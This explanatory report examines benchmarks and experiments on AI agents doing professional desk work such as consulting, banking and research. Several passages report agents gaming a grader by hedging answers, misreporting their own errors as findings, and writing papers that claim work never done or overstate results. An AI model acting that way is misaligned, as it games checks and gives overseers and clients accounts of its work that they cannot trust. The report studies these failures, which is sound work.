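A pass rate can jump, as it did from 4% to 15.8% in five months, even when the quality of AI's work improves steadily, because it only counts work that meets the required standard. If ten products go from 60% to 95% of the required quality, the pass rate stays at zero, and a small further improvement could take it to 100%. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET. They found little evidence that AI abilities arrive suddenly in text-based work, and found that AI improved continuously across a broad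 range of tasks.

### What Epoch AI's review found

Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents, which tests AI on the work of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. They expect AI systems that score higher on these tests to be more useful in practice. But even a very high score would not convince them that AI could take over whole professions, mainly because the tasks are so self-contained.

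In GDPval and the RLI, the instructions and attached files contain everything the agent needs or tell it what to look for. An employee usually has to work out which of many files matter and know the company's policies and plans. To test how much this matters, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. A client who asks how big the dental software market is gives even less guidance than these shortened instructions.

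OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* gives a similar explanation for why AI has advanced more slowly in general office work than in software. Office tasks often come with little context, are hard to specify and lack clear criteria for checking the result.

All three tests are also one-shot, so the agent works from a single set of instructions and hands in its product without asking questions or receiving feedback. This probably makes the tests less realistic, in ways that could both overstate and understate what agents can do. A consultant spends a lot of time finding out what the client wants, which the tests leave out. But an agent that could ask a question or revise a draft might fix many of the products that lost.

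Web access can also give models the benefit of hindsight. More than half of GDPval's tasks require online research, and about 5% are set at a time that has now passed. For example, one task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that does the task in 2026 can read what happened, while the professional may not have been able to. Even if hindsight turned every such task from a loss into a win, it would add only about five percentage points to a model's overall score. The effect could be much larger for an occupation whose work consists mostly of forecasts.

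Brand and Burnham suspect that the agents' scaffolds, also called harnesses, make AI look weaker than it is. The first RLI agents had only one hour per project. GDPval provides some direct evidence that setup matters. OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and look at its pages as images, and also improved its scaffold. After these changes, the share of agents that looked at their pages rose from 15% to 97%, and the new instructions raised the win rate by five points.

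GDPval scores may overstate how well OpenAI's models can do a job, because OpenAI trains them to do better on such tests. *Enterprise signals* credits part of the recent progress to "targeted efforts to improve performance on evaluations such as GDPval", a test that OpenAI designed and runs on its own models. This training is legitimate, since the tasks resemble real work, but scores could rise faster than the ability to do work that the test leaves out, such as handling vague requests.

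### Why GDPval can't rank all occupations

GDPval has no scores for roofers or cooks, but an occupation's absence doesn't necessarily mean it is less exposed. OpenAI chose occupations by total pay within each sector, so the benchmark also leaves out market research analysts, who rank very high in most exposure indices.

GDPval's tasks also cover only the digital part of each job. Registered nurses are among its 44 occupations, but a high AI win rate on their tasks would apply to their paperwork, not their care of patients. An exposure index can at least give the physical part of a nurse's job a score of 0, while GDPval leaves it out.

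Comparisons among the 44 occupations are not much more reliable. The published scores use only five tasks per occupation, so a model that would match professionals on half of all the tasks in an occupation could easily score 30% or 70%. Grading each task nine times does little to help, because the sample is still only five tasks. The standard also differs by occupation. If accountants submitted excellent work and sales managers submitted average work, AI would look better at sales management even if it were equally good at both.

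A score also depends on how hard the tasks are. In *GDPx*, a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) consider it a mistake to choose occupations by their share of GDP. They picked fields in which they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including finance and law, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. This is not evidence that AI got worse at finance after February, since the tasks are much harder.

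### From a win rate to a share of a job

It is tempting to interpret a 74% win-or-tie rate as meaning that AI can do 74% of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues' own calculation of time savings shows why that is wrong. A professional who uses a model has to check its product, and redo the task if the product isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × professional's time

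Here *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough, estimated from its score against professionals. On the 220 tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes, and review took 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a *w* of 39%, so the expected time was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%. For GPT-4o, with a *w* of 12.5%, using the model took longer than doing the task unaided. With these review times, a model has to succeed on more than about 28% of tasks to save time.

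If the win-or-tie rate *w* is 74% and the times stay the same, the expected time falls to 219 minutes, a saving of 46%. If tasks like these fill half of a financial analyst's week, and the other half is meetings, calls and work that depends on inside knowledge, AI would save about 23% of the week, despite its 74% win-or-tie rate.

The true saving could be higher. People get faster at reviewing with practice, and the formula counts a failed draft as worthless, although a professional could often correct it. A manager would normally review a junior analyst's work too, so not all of the 109 minutes is extra time.

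The formula also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. OpenAI asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. They judged about 3% of it catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or recommended fraud. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of comparisons, this is a little under 2% of everything it produced. A consultancy that delivers 100 studies a year could not accept two catastrophic ones, so it would have to keep paying for careful review even if the model's average work were better than its analysts'.

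## Tests on the work of consultants, bankers, lawyers and research staff

GDPval leaves out management consultants and covers each of its occupations with only a few tasks. Other researchers have tested agents in more depth on a few professions. In November 2026, the best agent got about 95% of the consulting tasks right on APEX-Agents. In the same month, none of six leading models tested on Epoch AI's everyday work met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These results can both be true because the two sets of tasks leave the agent very different amounts to decide.

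### How APEX-Agents works

APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce data for training and testing AI. It covers management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Mercor first asked 227 people in these fields how they spend their time. They reported spending only 47% of it on the core activities of their jobs, and the rest on meetings, communications, administration, learning and non-productive time. An agent that did only the core work, even perfectly, would therefore take over less than half of their working week.

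Practitioners created the material for *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Teams took on roles such as partner and analyst, with one person playing the client, and worked on an invented project for five to ten days. In one, consultants plan a five-year international expansion for a wellness company. The teams sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slide decks, and all of this became a "world" for an agent to explore. The 33 worlds contain an average of 166 files each, plus mail, chat, a calendar and office software. Vidgen and colleagues turned off web search to keep the results reproducible, so the test covers finding things in a project's files but not finding new sources.

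The practitioners wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each job. The agent gets a single request and must work out which files matter. One banking task is to calculate the price-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company, using the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings in financial statements from a particular date. The division is easy, but finding the right two numbers among more than 150 files is hard.

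The tasks are short. The practitioners estimated that each would take a professional 1.8 hours on average. Other experts did a fifth of the tasks from scratch and took 1.37 hours per task, less than the 1.70 hours estimated for those tasks.

Each task has a rubric of one to ten criteria, about four on average. The criteria cover only things the answer must contain, and an AI judge marks each one as met or not met. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 criteria. The main score is Pass@1, the share of tasks on which an agent meets every criterion in a single attempt.

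Few of the tasks require the agent to write anything like a report. Only 58 of the 480, including 11 of the 160 consulting tasks, involve creating or editing a file. In the rest, the agent replies with a short message.

### The January 2026 results

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest Pass@1 in January, at 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 23.0%. The best scores were 27.3% in banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in consulting.

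These scores may be a little too low. While writing the tasks, the practitioners could try them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and make the tasks harder in response. All three models scored about 18%, below Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which were not available to the task writers. The gap could reflect differences in ability, but writing tasks to be hard for particular models would also lower those models' scores.

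Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of tasks at least once and 13.4% all eight times. If it had had the same 24% chance of passing each task, it would have passed 89% at least once and almost none all eight times. Instead, it always passed some tasks, always failed more than 60%, and was inconsistent on about 23%. METR found a similar split on software tasks. The inconsistent tasks are awkward for employers, because a correct answer to one request doesn't guarantee a correct answer to a similar one later.

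### Version 1.1 and the November leaderboard

In July, Mercor noticed that some agents were raising their scores by hedging. The judge checked only whether the right answer appeared, so an agent that gave several answers had a better chance of passing. For example, if the correct size of the dental software market were €36 million, an agent could write "€36 million, or €40 million if the estimate starts from total software spending" and get full credit.

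Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, describe the new version that Mercor released in September. They kept 80 tasks per job, half the original number, and had experts audit them three times so that each has one correct answer. Some of the information that determines the answer is in emails or other project documents, as it often would be at work. The instructions tell agents to look there and not to hedge, and a new judge gives hedged answers a score of zero.

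This rule suits tasks whose files contain enough information to determine the answer. It would work poorly for a real market study, where the share of practices that would buy the software is a guess and an honest analyst would give a range. Bennett and colleagues accept that hedging can be right when information is missing.

Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version in September, with a Pass@1 of 68.6%. By November, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, which hosts the leaderboard, had much higher scores:

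| Job | Best score, January 2026 (original version) | Best score, November 2026 (version 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Management consulting | 22.7% (GPT-5.2) | 95.3% (Gemini 4 Neon) |
| Investment banking | 27.3% (GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) | 86.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Corporate law | 25.9% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 76.7% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

The November percentages aren't labeled with a metric, and Mercor's descriptions of its main metric conflict. The leaderboard's FAQ gives it as the mean score, which is the average share of criteria met, but Bennett and colleagues ranked models by Pass@1. The two metrics can give very different results. In January, the best mean score was 39.5% and the best Pass@1 was 24.0%.

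The leaderboard's scores are very likely Pass@1 rates rather than mean scores. If each agent made four attempts at each of 80 tasks per job, as in September, its Pass@1 would be a number of successes out of 320. For example, 305 successes give 95.3%. Eight of the nine scores listed, three for each job, match such a fraction, and the ninth would match if one attempt were missing. Only about a third of percentages with one decimal place match, so mean scores would produce eight or more matches less than once in a thousand times.

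Even so, the table doesn't show that agents became four times as good at consulting in ten months. Bennett and colleagues say that clearer tasks raised scores overall, although the penalty for hedging lowered some. Mercor published the original tasks with model answers in January, so developers could have trained later models on them, deliberately or not. It also sells training data from the same network of experts. Models trained on such data would really get better at this kind of task, but the skill may not carry over to work that looks different.

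The rise from September to November is better evidence, because the tasks were the same. Fable 5.1 scored 68.6% across all three jobs in September. In November a different model led in each job, so no single model can have scored above the average of the three leading results, 86.3%. The improvement over Fable 5.1's score in two months could therefore still be large, up to 17.7 percentage points.

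The jobs also changed order between the versions, with consulting's best score going from the lowest in January to the highest now. Neither order is a good guide to which profession is more exposed, because the score depends on how hard each group of practitioners made its tasks.

### Consistency and looking for information

In September, GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model on version 1.1, getting 135 of 240 tasks (56.3%) right in all four attempts. A firm that uses an agent has no rubric to mark the answers against, but it can run the agent several times and have someone check any task where the answers differ. This wouldn't catch a mistake that the agent makes every time.

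Much of the inconsistency came from whether an agent looked for missing information. Bennett and colleagues report that the same model would sometimes search a project's emails and find the convention it needed, and other times not look at all. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the emails on 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so on only about 15%, despite the instructions. When those two did search, they scored considerably higher. A new analyst who never read the project emails would make the same mistakes, and better instructions or training can probably fix most of this.

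### A junior banker's whole assignment

In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) report that bankers who reviewed APEX-Agents and GDPval thought the tasks were too simple and left out essential parts of a junior banker's job. Lau and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Handshake AI, built a harder test with 502 current and former investment bankers.

It has 100 tasks, which took bankers five hours on average and up to 21. The agent gets a request much like one from a senior banker, a folder of documents, company filings and a market data service. It often has to return several files that belong together, such as a valuation model in Excel with slides and a memo based on it. The rubrics have about 150 criteria on average, compared with about three for the banking tasks in the original APEX-Agents. Each criterion carries a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10, and

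score = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight × 100

A high score can hide a mistake that makes the work unusable. For example, an agent that misses one critical criterion with a weight of 10 out of a total of 600 still scores 98.3%, but no banker would send its work to a client.

Lau and colleagues tested nine models from early 2026 or before. The best, GPT-5.4, failed nearly half of the criteria and met every critical criterion on only 2% of tasks. Bankers also rated the models' work from 1 (unusable) to 5 (ready to send to a senior colleague without changes), and none of it got a 5. Lau and colleagues therefore set a more lenient pass mark, the score that best separated work needing light edits at most (rated 4 or 5) from the rest. By that standard, GPT-5.4 passed 16% of tasks, and nearly half of the models passed no more than 4%.

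GPT-5.4 passed 13% of tasks in all three attempts, so the few tasks it could do, it could do fairly reliably.

The abstract highlights failures of consistency between files. If a banker changes the growth rate in the spreadsheet, the valuation on slide 12 and the sentence about it in the memo have to change too. Larger products also have more things that must be right. An agent that meets each criterion 99% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of three criteria 97% of the time and all of 150 only 22% of the time. Real errors tend to come in clusters, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it helps explain how an agent can be good at extracting one ratio and poor at a complete valuation.

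These results are old for this field. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI had only just begun to optimise their models for investment banking, and both have since released several stronger models. The 16% is almost certainly far too low for current agents. The banking scores on APEX-Agents can't show by how much, because those tasks are much shorter.

### Epoch AI's own work

*How close is AI to taking my job* describes Epoch AI's first test of whether agents could do the jobs of its own staff, who study AI. The agents attempted three tasks that staff had already done and failed all of them. Anson Ho, the researcher who ran the test, forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

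In October 2026, Epoch published a larger test, the first of its Epoch Automation Reports. It used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each of six models got about as much context as a new employee would, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help.

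In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. The score is the average share of rubric items the work met, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye warn against interpreting 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier items. They say Epoch would have rejected or revised every product if an employee had submitted it.

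Models did best on coding and data analysis and worst on tasks that needed judgement. They could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments worth running. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A human researcher could easily set the limit too low, but should suspect a mistake when a fifth of the results are blank.

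Fable 5.1 also did poorly on a design task. It received many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. The agent had all the material it needed, but nobody had written down what makes Epoch's charts good.

The score understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the team keeps removing tasks that models already do well, the average could stay well below 100% for years while agents take over more of the work.

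In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. None met the employee standard, a demanding threshold that models could have improved a lot without reaching. Fable 5.2 also scored 80.9% on APEX-Agents' banking tasks that month, so a model can score high on those tasks and still fall short on a research group's ordinary work.

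Eleven tasks from one small organisation are too few to represent research jobs, and with one attempt per task, chance could strongly affect the results. Epoch's staff also set the standard for work they do themselves. They know best what good work looks like there, but they may judge a machine more strictly than they would a new colleague.

### Unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a much more open task. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, whose answer wasn't on the web, and asked it to write its own publishable paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

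One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect that a model for tabular data has been given data unlike its training data. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. They could send drafts to several AI reviewers.

Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The authors criticised the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work.

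The agents did the technical work well. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. They needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran them. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

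The agents tested each of those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and when the result was weak, they moved on to something less ambitious. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the goal was impossible. Neither agent started over, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

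Criticism didn't help the agents much. Their own AI reviewer rejected every draft and found many of the faults that human experts found later, including the hand-picked data. But it listed these faults among many minor complaints, and the agents gave every complaint the same weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

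An agent writing a market study could easily admit a weakness without fixing it. Suppose a reviewer points out that it has no evidence for its claim that 60% of practices would buy the software. The agent could look for a survey, estimate the share from a similar country, or tell the client that someone needs to ring practice managers. Adding a sentence that admits the lack of evidence is quickest and makes the report more honest, but the client still can't rely on the number.

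Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their setup had caused the earlier mistakes. This agent found better data but made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its money differently, using the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the final experiments.

The evidence is limited. The test covered only two research questions, and the graders had spent months on their own answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit something, so they couldn't report that they had failed. The lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Without these limits, a paper scored 1 out of 6 would still have been rejected, but top conferences set a far higher standard than most consulting reports have to meet.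 Newer models have since replaced both of those tested.

### Accuracy and sourcing in long reports

Readers can check less of a report the longer it is. The best recent evidence on whether agents' long reports describe the underlying work truthfully comes from a test in which agents wrote scientific papers. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper and the conditions that any good follow-up must meet. Nine leading agents each wrote 15 papers, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science.

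None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 (84%) failed an integrity check. Most often, the paper reported work the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

This is worrying for desk research because a client normally sees only the final report. An agent may write "we checked the estimate against the national register" without having opened the register, and the client could not tell from the report. However, the test compares papers with the record of the agents' experiments, so it does not measure how often a cited web page fails to support the sentence that cites it. Writing a physics paper also involves many more steps that an agent could skip and then claim to have done.

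Kirgis and colleagues found much less of this. They read the agents' logs and saw no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. That suggests a separate checking step can remove many false claims, although two projects are little evidence compared with 135 papers.

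Another test from Epoch suggests the opposite. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

The newest models may be better. Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or made-up facts. Mollick is an experienced user, but it is hard to tell from a result alone whether an agent has given a false account of how it reached that result. Checking the agent's record, as *Into the Unknown* did, is more reliable.

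### What agents finish

Agents' success at a task is better explained by whether someone has already settled what a correct answer looks like than by the task's length. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, agents kept complicated technical work going for days, while Epoch's agents failed at a single chart.

The dental software request could appear in any of these tests. On APEX-Agents, the project folder would contain a register of practices, a price list and an email from the partner excluding orthodontists. The agent would have to find the relevant figures and multiply them. Current agents nearly always get consulting tasks like this right. A BankerToolBench version would also require the agent to build the spreadsheet, slides and memo, and keep the figures consistent across all three. Early-2026 models rarely managed this with banking work, but each step is well defined and can be checked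 by a person, so progress should be fairly quick.

If the client instead asks whether to enter the market at all, someone has to decide what evidence would answer the question. The size of the market might hardly matter, for example, because two competitors have signed most practices to five-year contracts. An analyst who discovers this halfway through should drop the original plan and study the contracts. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers never made a change that large. Epoch's models also did worse on open-ended tasks, such as designing experiments and interpreting results, than on well-defined ones.

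Developers may find it harder to train agents to do this because training needs a way to score each attempt, which is the reasoning behind Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might supply the score, since theirs identified many of the right faults. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

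In consultancies, a manager decides what the client needs to know, and a junior analyst gets a request with the definitions, sources and format largely settled. The tests therefore suggest that agents can do more of the analyst's work than the manager's, a difference that occupational exposure scores can't capture. This division of work isn't fixed, because every instruction a manager writes down, such as which practices to count or how a good chart should look, turns some judgement into something an agent can follow.

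## Experiments with consultants and analysts who use AI

Tests of agents working alone leave out the person who would normally set the task, correct the draft and sign it off. Randomised experiments include that person. The best-known ones with consultants used chatbots, but experiments with agents are newer and harder to interpret.

### The 2023 Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of an experiment run in 2023, three years before publication. In it, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did realistic consulting tasks with or without GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Most were early in their careers, and the exercise could affect their annual bonuses, which gave them a reason to try.

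Before the main task, every consultant did a similar one without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training on how to use it. About half (385) developed a shoe for a neglected market, answering up to 18 questions that ranged from brainstorming to drafting a press release. The other 373 advised a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer.

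| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality, 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe task: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe task: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: how convincing, 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, AI users completed 12.2% more questions, worked 25.1% faster and got grades about 32% higher. Graders with a background in footwear design found a slightly larger gain in grades. When graders with that background rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gain was 12% to 14%.

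On the brand case, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those who didn't. AI users who had received training did worst, although the evidence that they did worse than untrained AI users is weak. The training may have made consultants trust the tool more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

AI users' recommendations were also more convincing, even when they were wrong. AI users who chose the wrong brand scored about 7 out of 10 for how well they argued their case, while consultants who chose the right brand without AI averaged 6. A partner who judged the work by how persuasive it sounded would therefore tend to prefer the AI users' wrong answers to the correct answers written without AI.

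Neither result applies to consulting as a whole. The researchers tested and adjusted the tasks in advance so that GPT-4 would do well on one kind and mislead people on the other, and they included only one misleading task. The experiment didn't measure how much of a consultant's week resembles either kind. Current agents would probably do much better on the brand case, since they get nearly all of APEX-Agents' consulting tasks right, some of which also depend on a detail buried in a document.

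### Consultants, data analysts and managers with 13 models

Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested whether stronger models help people more. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did one task from their profession, such as revising a report on a company's expansion or evaluating a supplier's contract. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 models of different ages and sizes. Merali recruited most of them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and rejected about 90% of applicants. Those who remained reported earning more than $40,000 a year, and 79% had at least three years' experience.

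Participants earned $15 per task, plus another $15 if an expert in the field graded their work at least 5 out of 7. AI raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91, a gain of 0.60 after Merali adjusted for profession and task. Base earnings per minute rose by 81%, and total earnings, including the bonus, rose by 146%.

The time saved is much less certain than it appears from these figures. Basic pay was the same for every task, so if everyone had worked at the same pace, an 81% rise in earnings per minute would mean 45% less time. But participants took about 26 minutes on average, and those without AI took about 25, so AI probably saved little time, if any. The most likely explanation is that very quick submissions dominate the average of earnings per minute. For example, two hypothetical consultants who are each paid $15 and take 25 minutes earn $0.60 a minute. If AI cuts one's time to eight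 minutes and raises the other's to 42, they earn $1.12 a minute on average, 86% more, but their average time is still 25 minutes.

Merali also estimated that each year of progress in AI models cuts the time per task by about 8%. At that rate, a model released three years after ChatGPT would save about 22% of the time a task takes without AI. This seems a safer estimate than 45%.

AI helped less with tasks that needed several steps and outside tools, such as making a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it, or extracting figures from several PDFs of more than 100 pages and running statistical tests on them. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if AI helped equally with both kinds of task.

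| Gain from AI | Analysis and writing | Several steps and tools | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade, out of 7 | +0.82 | +0.27 | 0.11 |
| Basic earnings per minute | +$0.83 | +$0.18 | 0.050 |
| Total earnings per minute | +$1.58 | +$0.34 | 0.043 |

The difference in grades is not statistically significant. The difference in earnings is borderline significant, but it depends on the same average that makes the time savings hard to interpret. The estimated gain of 0.27 is also not statistically distinguishable from zero. Merali calls the multi-step tasks "agentic", but participants had only a text chatbot, so they had to open the files, build the timeline and send the email themselves. Current research agents do much of that work, so the weak result is little evidence of how much agents help.

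Merali's most surprising finding is that, on the analysis and writing tasks, people using the strongest models handed in worse work than those models produced alone. People working without AI averaged 3.52 for quality, and people with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had. That was better than the weakest models scored alone (3.3 to 3.7), but the strongest models' scores reached 6 or more.

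Merali concludes that people lower the quality of a strong model's work towards their own level. This is plausible, but the payment rules may have contributed. Submissions graded 0 or 1 earned nothing, and graders gave these grades partly for signs that a bot had done the work, so participants had a reason to rewrite a good answer in their own words. Some participants may also have asked the model for help with only parts of the task and never seen the complete answer it could have written.

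### Experiments with agents

*Beyond Black Boxes* is the closest of these experiments to a direct comparison of agents and chatbots for business work. In December 2024, the researchers asked 976 managers to plan a startup that would halve food waste in restaurants within five years. The managers then revised their plans alone, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat, or with a system of three agents that also ran on GPT-4o. One agent decided where to send each message, one proposed strategies, and one explained and coached.

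Experts graded the plans before and after revision on a five-point scale. Managers with the chatbot improved their plans by 0.26 points more than managers without AI did. Managers with the agents improved their plans no more than those without AI, but their estimates of the startup's chance of success rose by 3.3 percentage points more.

The exception was managers with at least ten years of managerial experience, whose plans improved by 0.42 points more with the agents than without AI. The three groups included only 184 such managers, and the researchers checked many outcomes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The system was also a simplified version of one with ten agents, and it helped managers develop an argument but did not search for evidence as a research agent would.

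Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran a larger experiment on work that marketing specialists do. They randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank. People paired with an agent produced 50% more ads each, with better text but worse images. However, the agent did not fully replace a second person's output. If two people working together make ten ads, or five each, one person with an agent makes 7.5.

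The evidence from finance is weaker. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) describes a test of a new AI system with 48 finance professionals. Compared with using older accounting software that requires structured queries, investment analysts saved 38% of their time, accountants and auditors 52%, and financial managers 63%. Some of the saving probably came from not having to write those queries. The researchers were also testing their own system.

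Some experiments have found that AI makes people less productive. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) cites an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which AI in 2025 reduced productivity by 19%, and notes that results vary a lot with the setting and tool. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), four experienced engineers finished four of 21 tasks with an agent running on the company's own computers, compared with 14 of 21 without it. This shows that an agent can slow skilled people down, but it is a poor guide to desk research because programming industrial robots requires spatial understanding that the agent lacked.

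### Novices and experts

In the BCG experiment, the consultants who had scored lowest on the first task gained the most from AI. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that the lower half improved by 31% and the upper half by 11%.

This gap probably exaggerates how much more AI helped the lower-scoring half. It comes from comparing AI users' scores before and after they got AI, and people who do badly on one task tend to do better on the next, because some of them were unlucky the first time. Across the whole experiment, scoring one point higher on the first task predicted a score only 0.17 points higher on the shoe task, so the two halves would probably have ended up close together even without AI.

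Other experiments also suggest that less skilled workers gain more from AI, at least on simple work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave law students GPT-4 and found large gains in speed and small, uneven gains in quality, with the lowest-skilled students improving most. *AI and jobs*, a review of the experiments by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, but that the evidence on complex tasks is mixed.

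Larger gains for novices could be good or bad for junior analysts, depending on how they arise. If AI helps first-year analysts do work that used to need three years' experience, they become better value and consultancies have a reason to hire more of them. But if analysts mostly pass on the AI's answers, their managers could ask the AI directly. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and warn that it may explain some of the gains attributed to inexperienced workers in experiments. The same concern applies to the shoe task, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 could answer it well from simple prompts.

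Experienced people have a different advantage, which lies in how they use the agents. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, experienced managers more often asked the agents to evaluate and refine their ideas. Managers with doctorates were more likely to hand over the whole task, and 64% of those using the agents asked only one question. Their confidence rose a lot, but their plans did not improve significantly. Experience with AI may matter as much as experience in the job, since the robotics engineers' success with their agent depended more on their experience with AI.

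A firm that stops training juniors will eventually run out of experienced people. Some encouraging evidence suggests that AI doesn't have to get in the way of learning. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a randomised study in which about 100 upper-level law students did a sequence of legal tasks. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early on did better later, even without it. It also discusses risks in using AI to revise legal analysis. Law students may be more motivated to learn than an analyst with a deadline, so the result might not carry over to consultancies.

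### Why a speed-up doesn't show that the person can go

Most of these experiments compare people without AI to people using it. To learn whether the person is still needed, researchers would also have to test the AI alone and judge it by the same standard. In the BCG brand case, a consultant who just pasted in the materials would have got the wrong answer, yet 60% to 71% of AI users got it right. Many must have corrected or guided the model, so they contributed a lot even though they did worse than consultants without AI.

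Merali did test the models alone, and the strongest did better than people using them. This is evidence that a person adds little or even does harm on short written tasks that come with all the necessary information. But somebody had already decided what to ask, collected the material and defined a good answer, which is part of the job in a consultancy.

Removing the analyst also moves work to someone else. Suppose the dental market study took an analyst 40 hours and now takes 20 with AI, at €50 an hour, while a partner spends three hours on it at €250 an hour. The study now costs €1,750. If the firm drops the analyst, the partner has to instruct the agent and check its sources. Before paying for the agent, the cost rises to €2,000 if this adds five hours of the partner's time, and falls to €1,250 if it adds two. An experiment that measures only the analyst's time can't show whether removing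 the analyst would save money.

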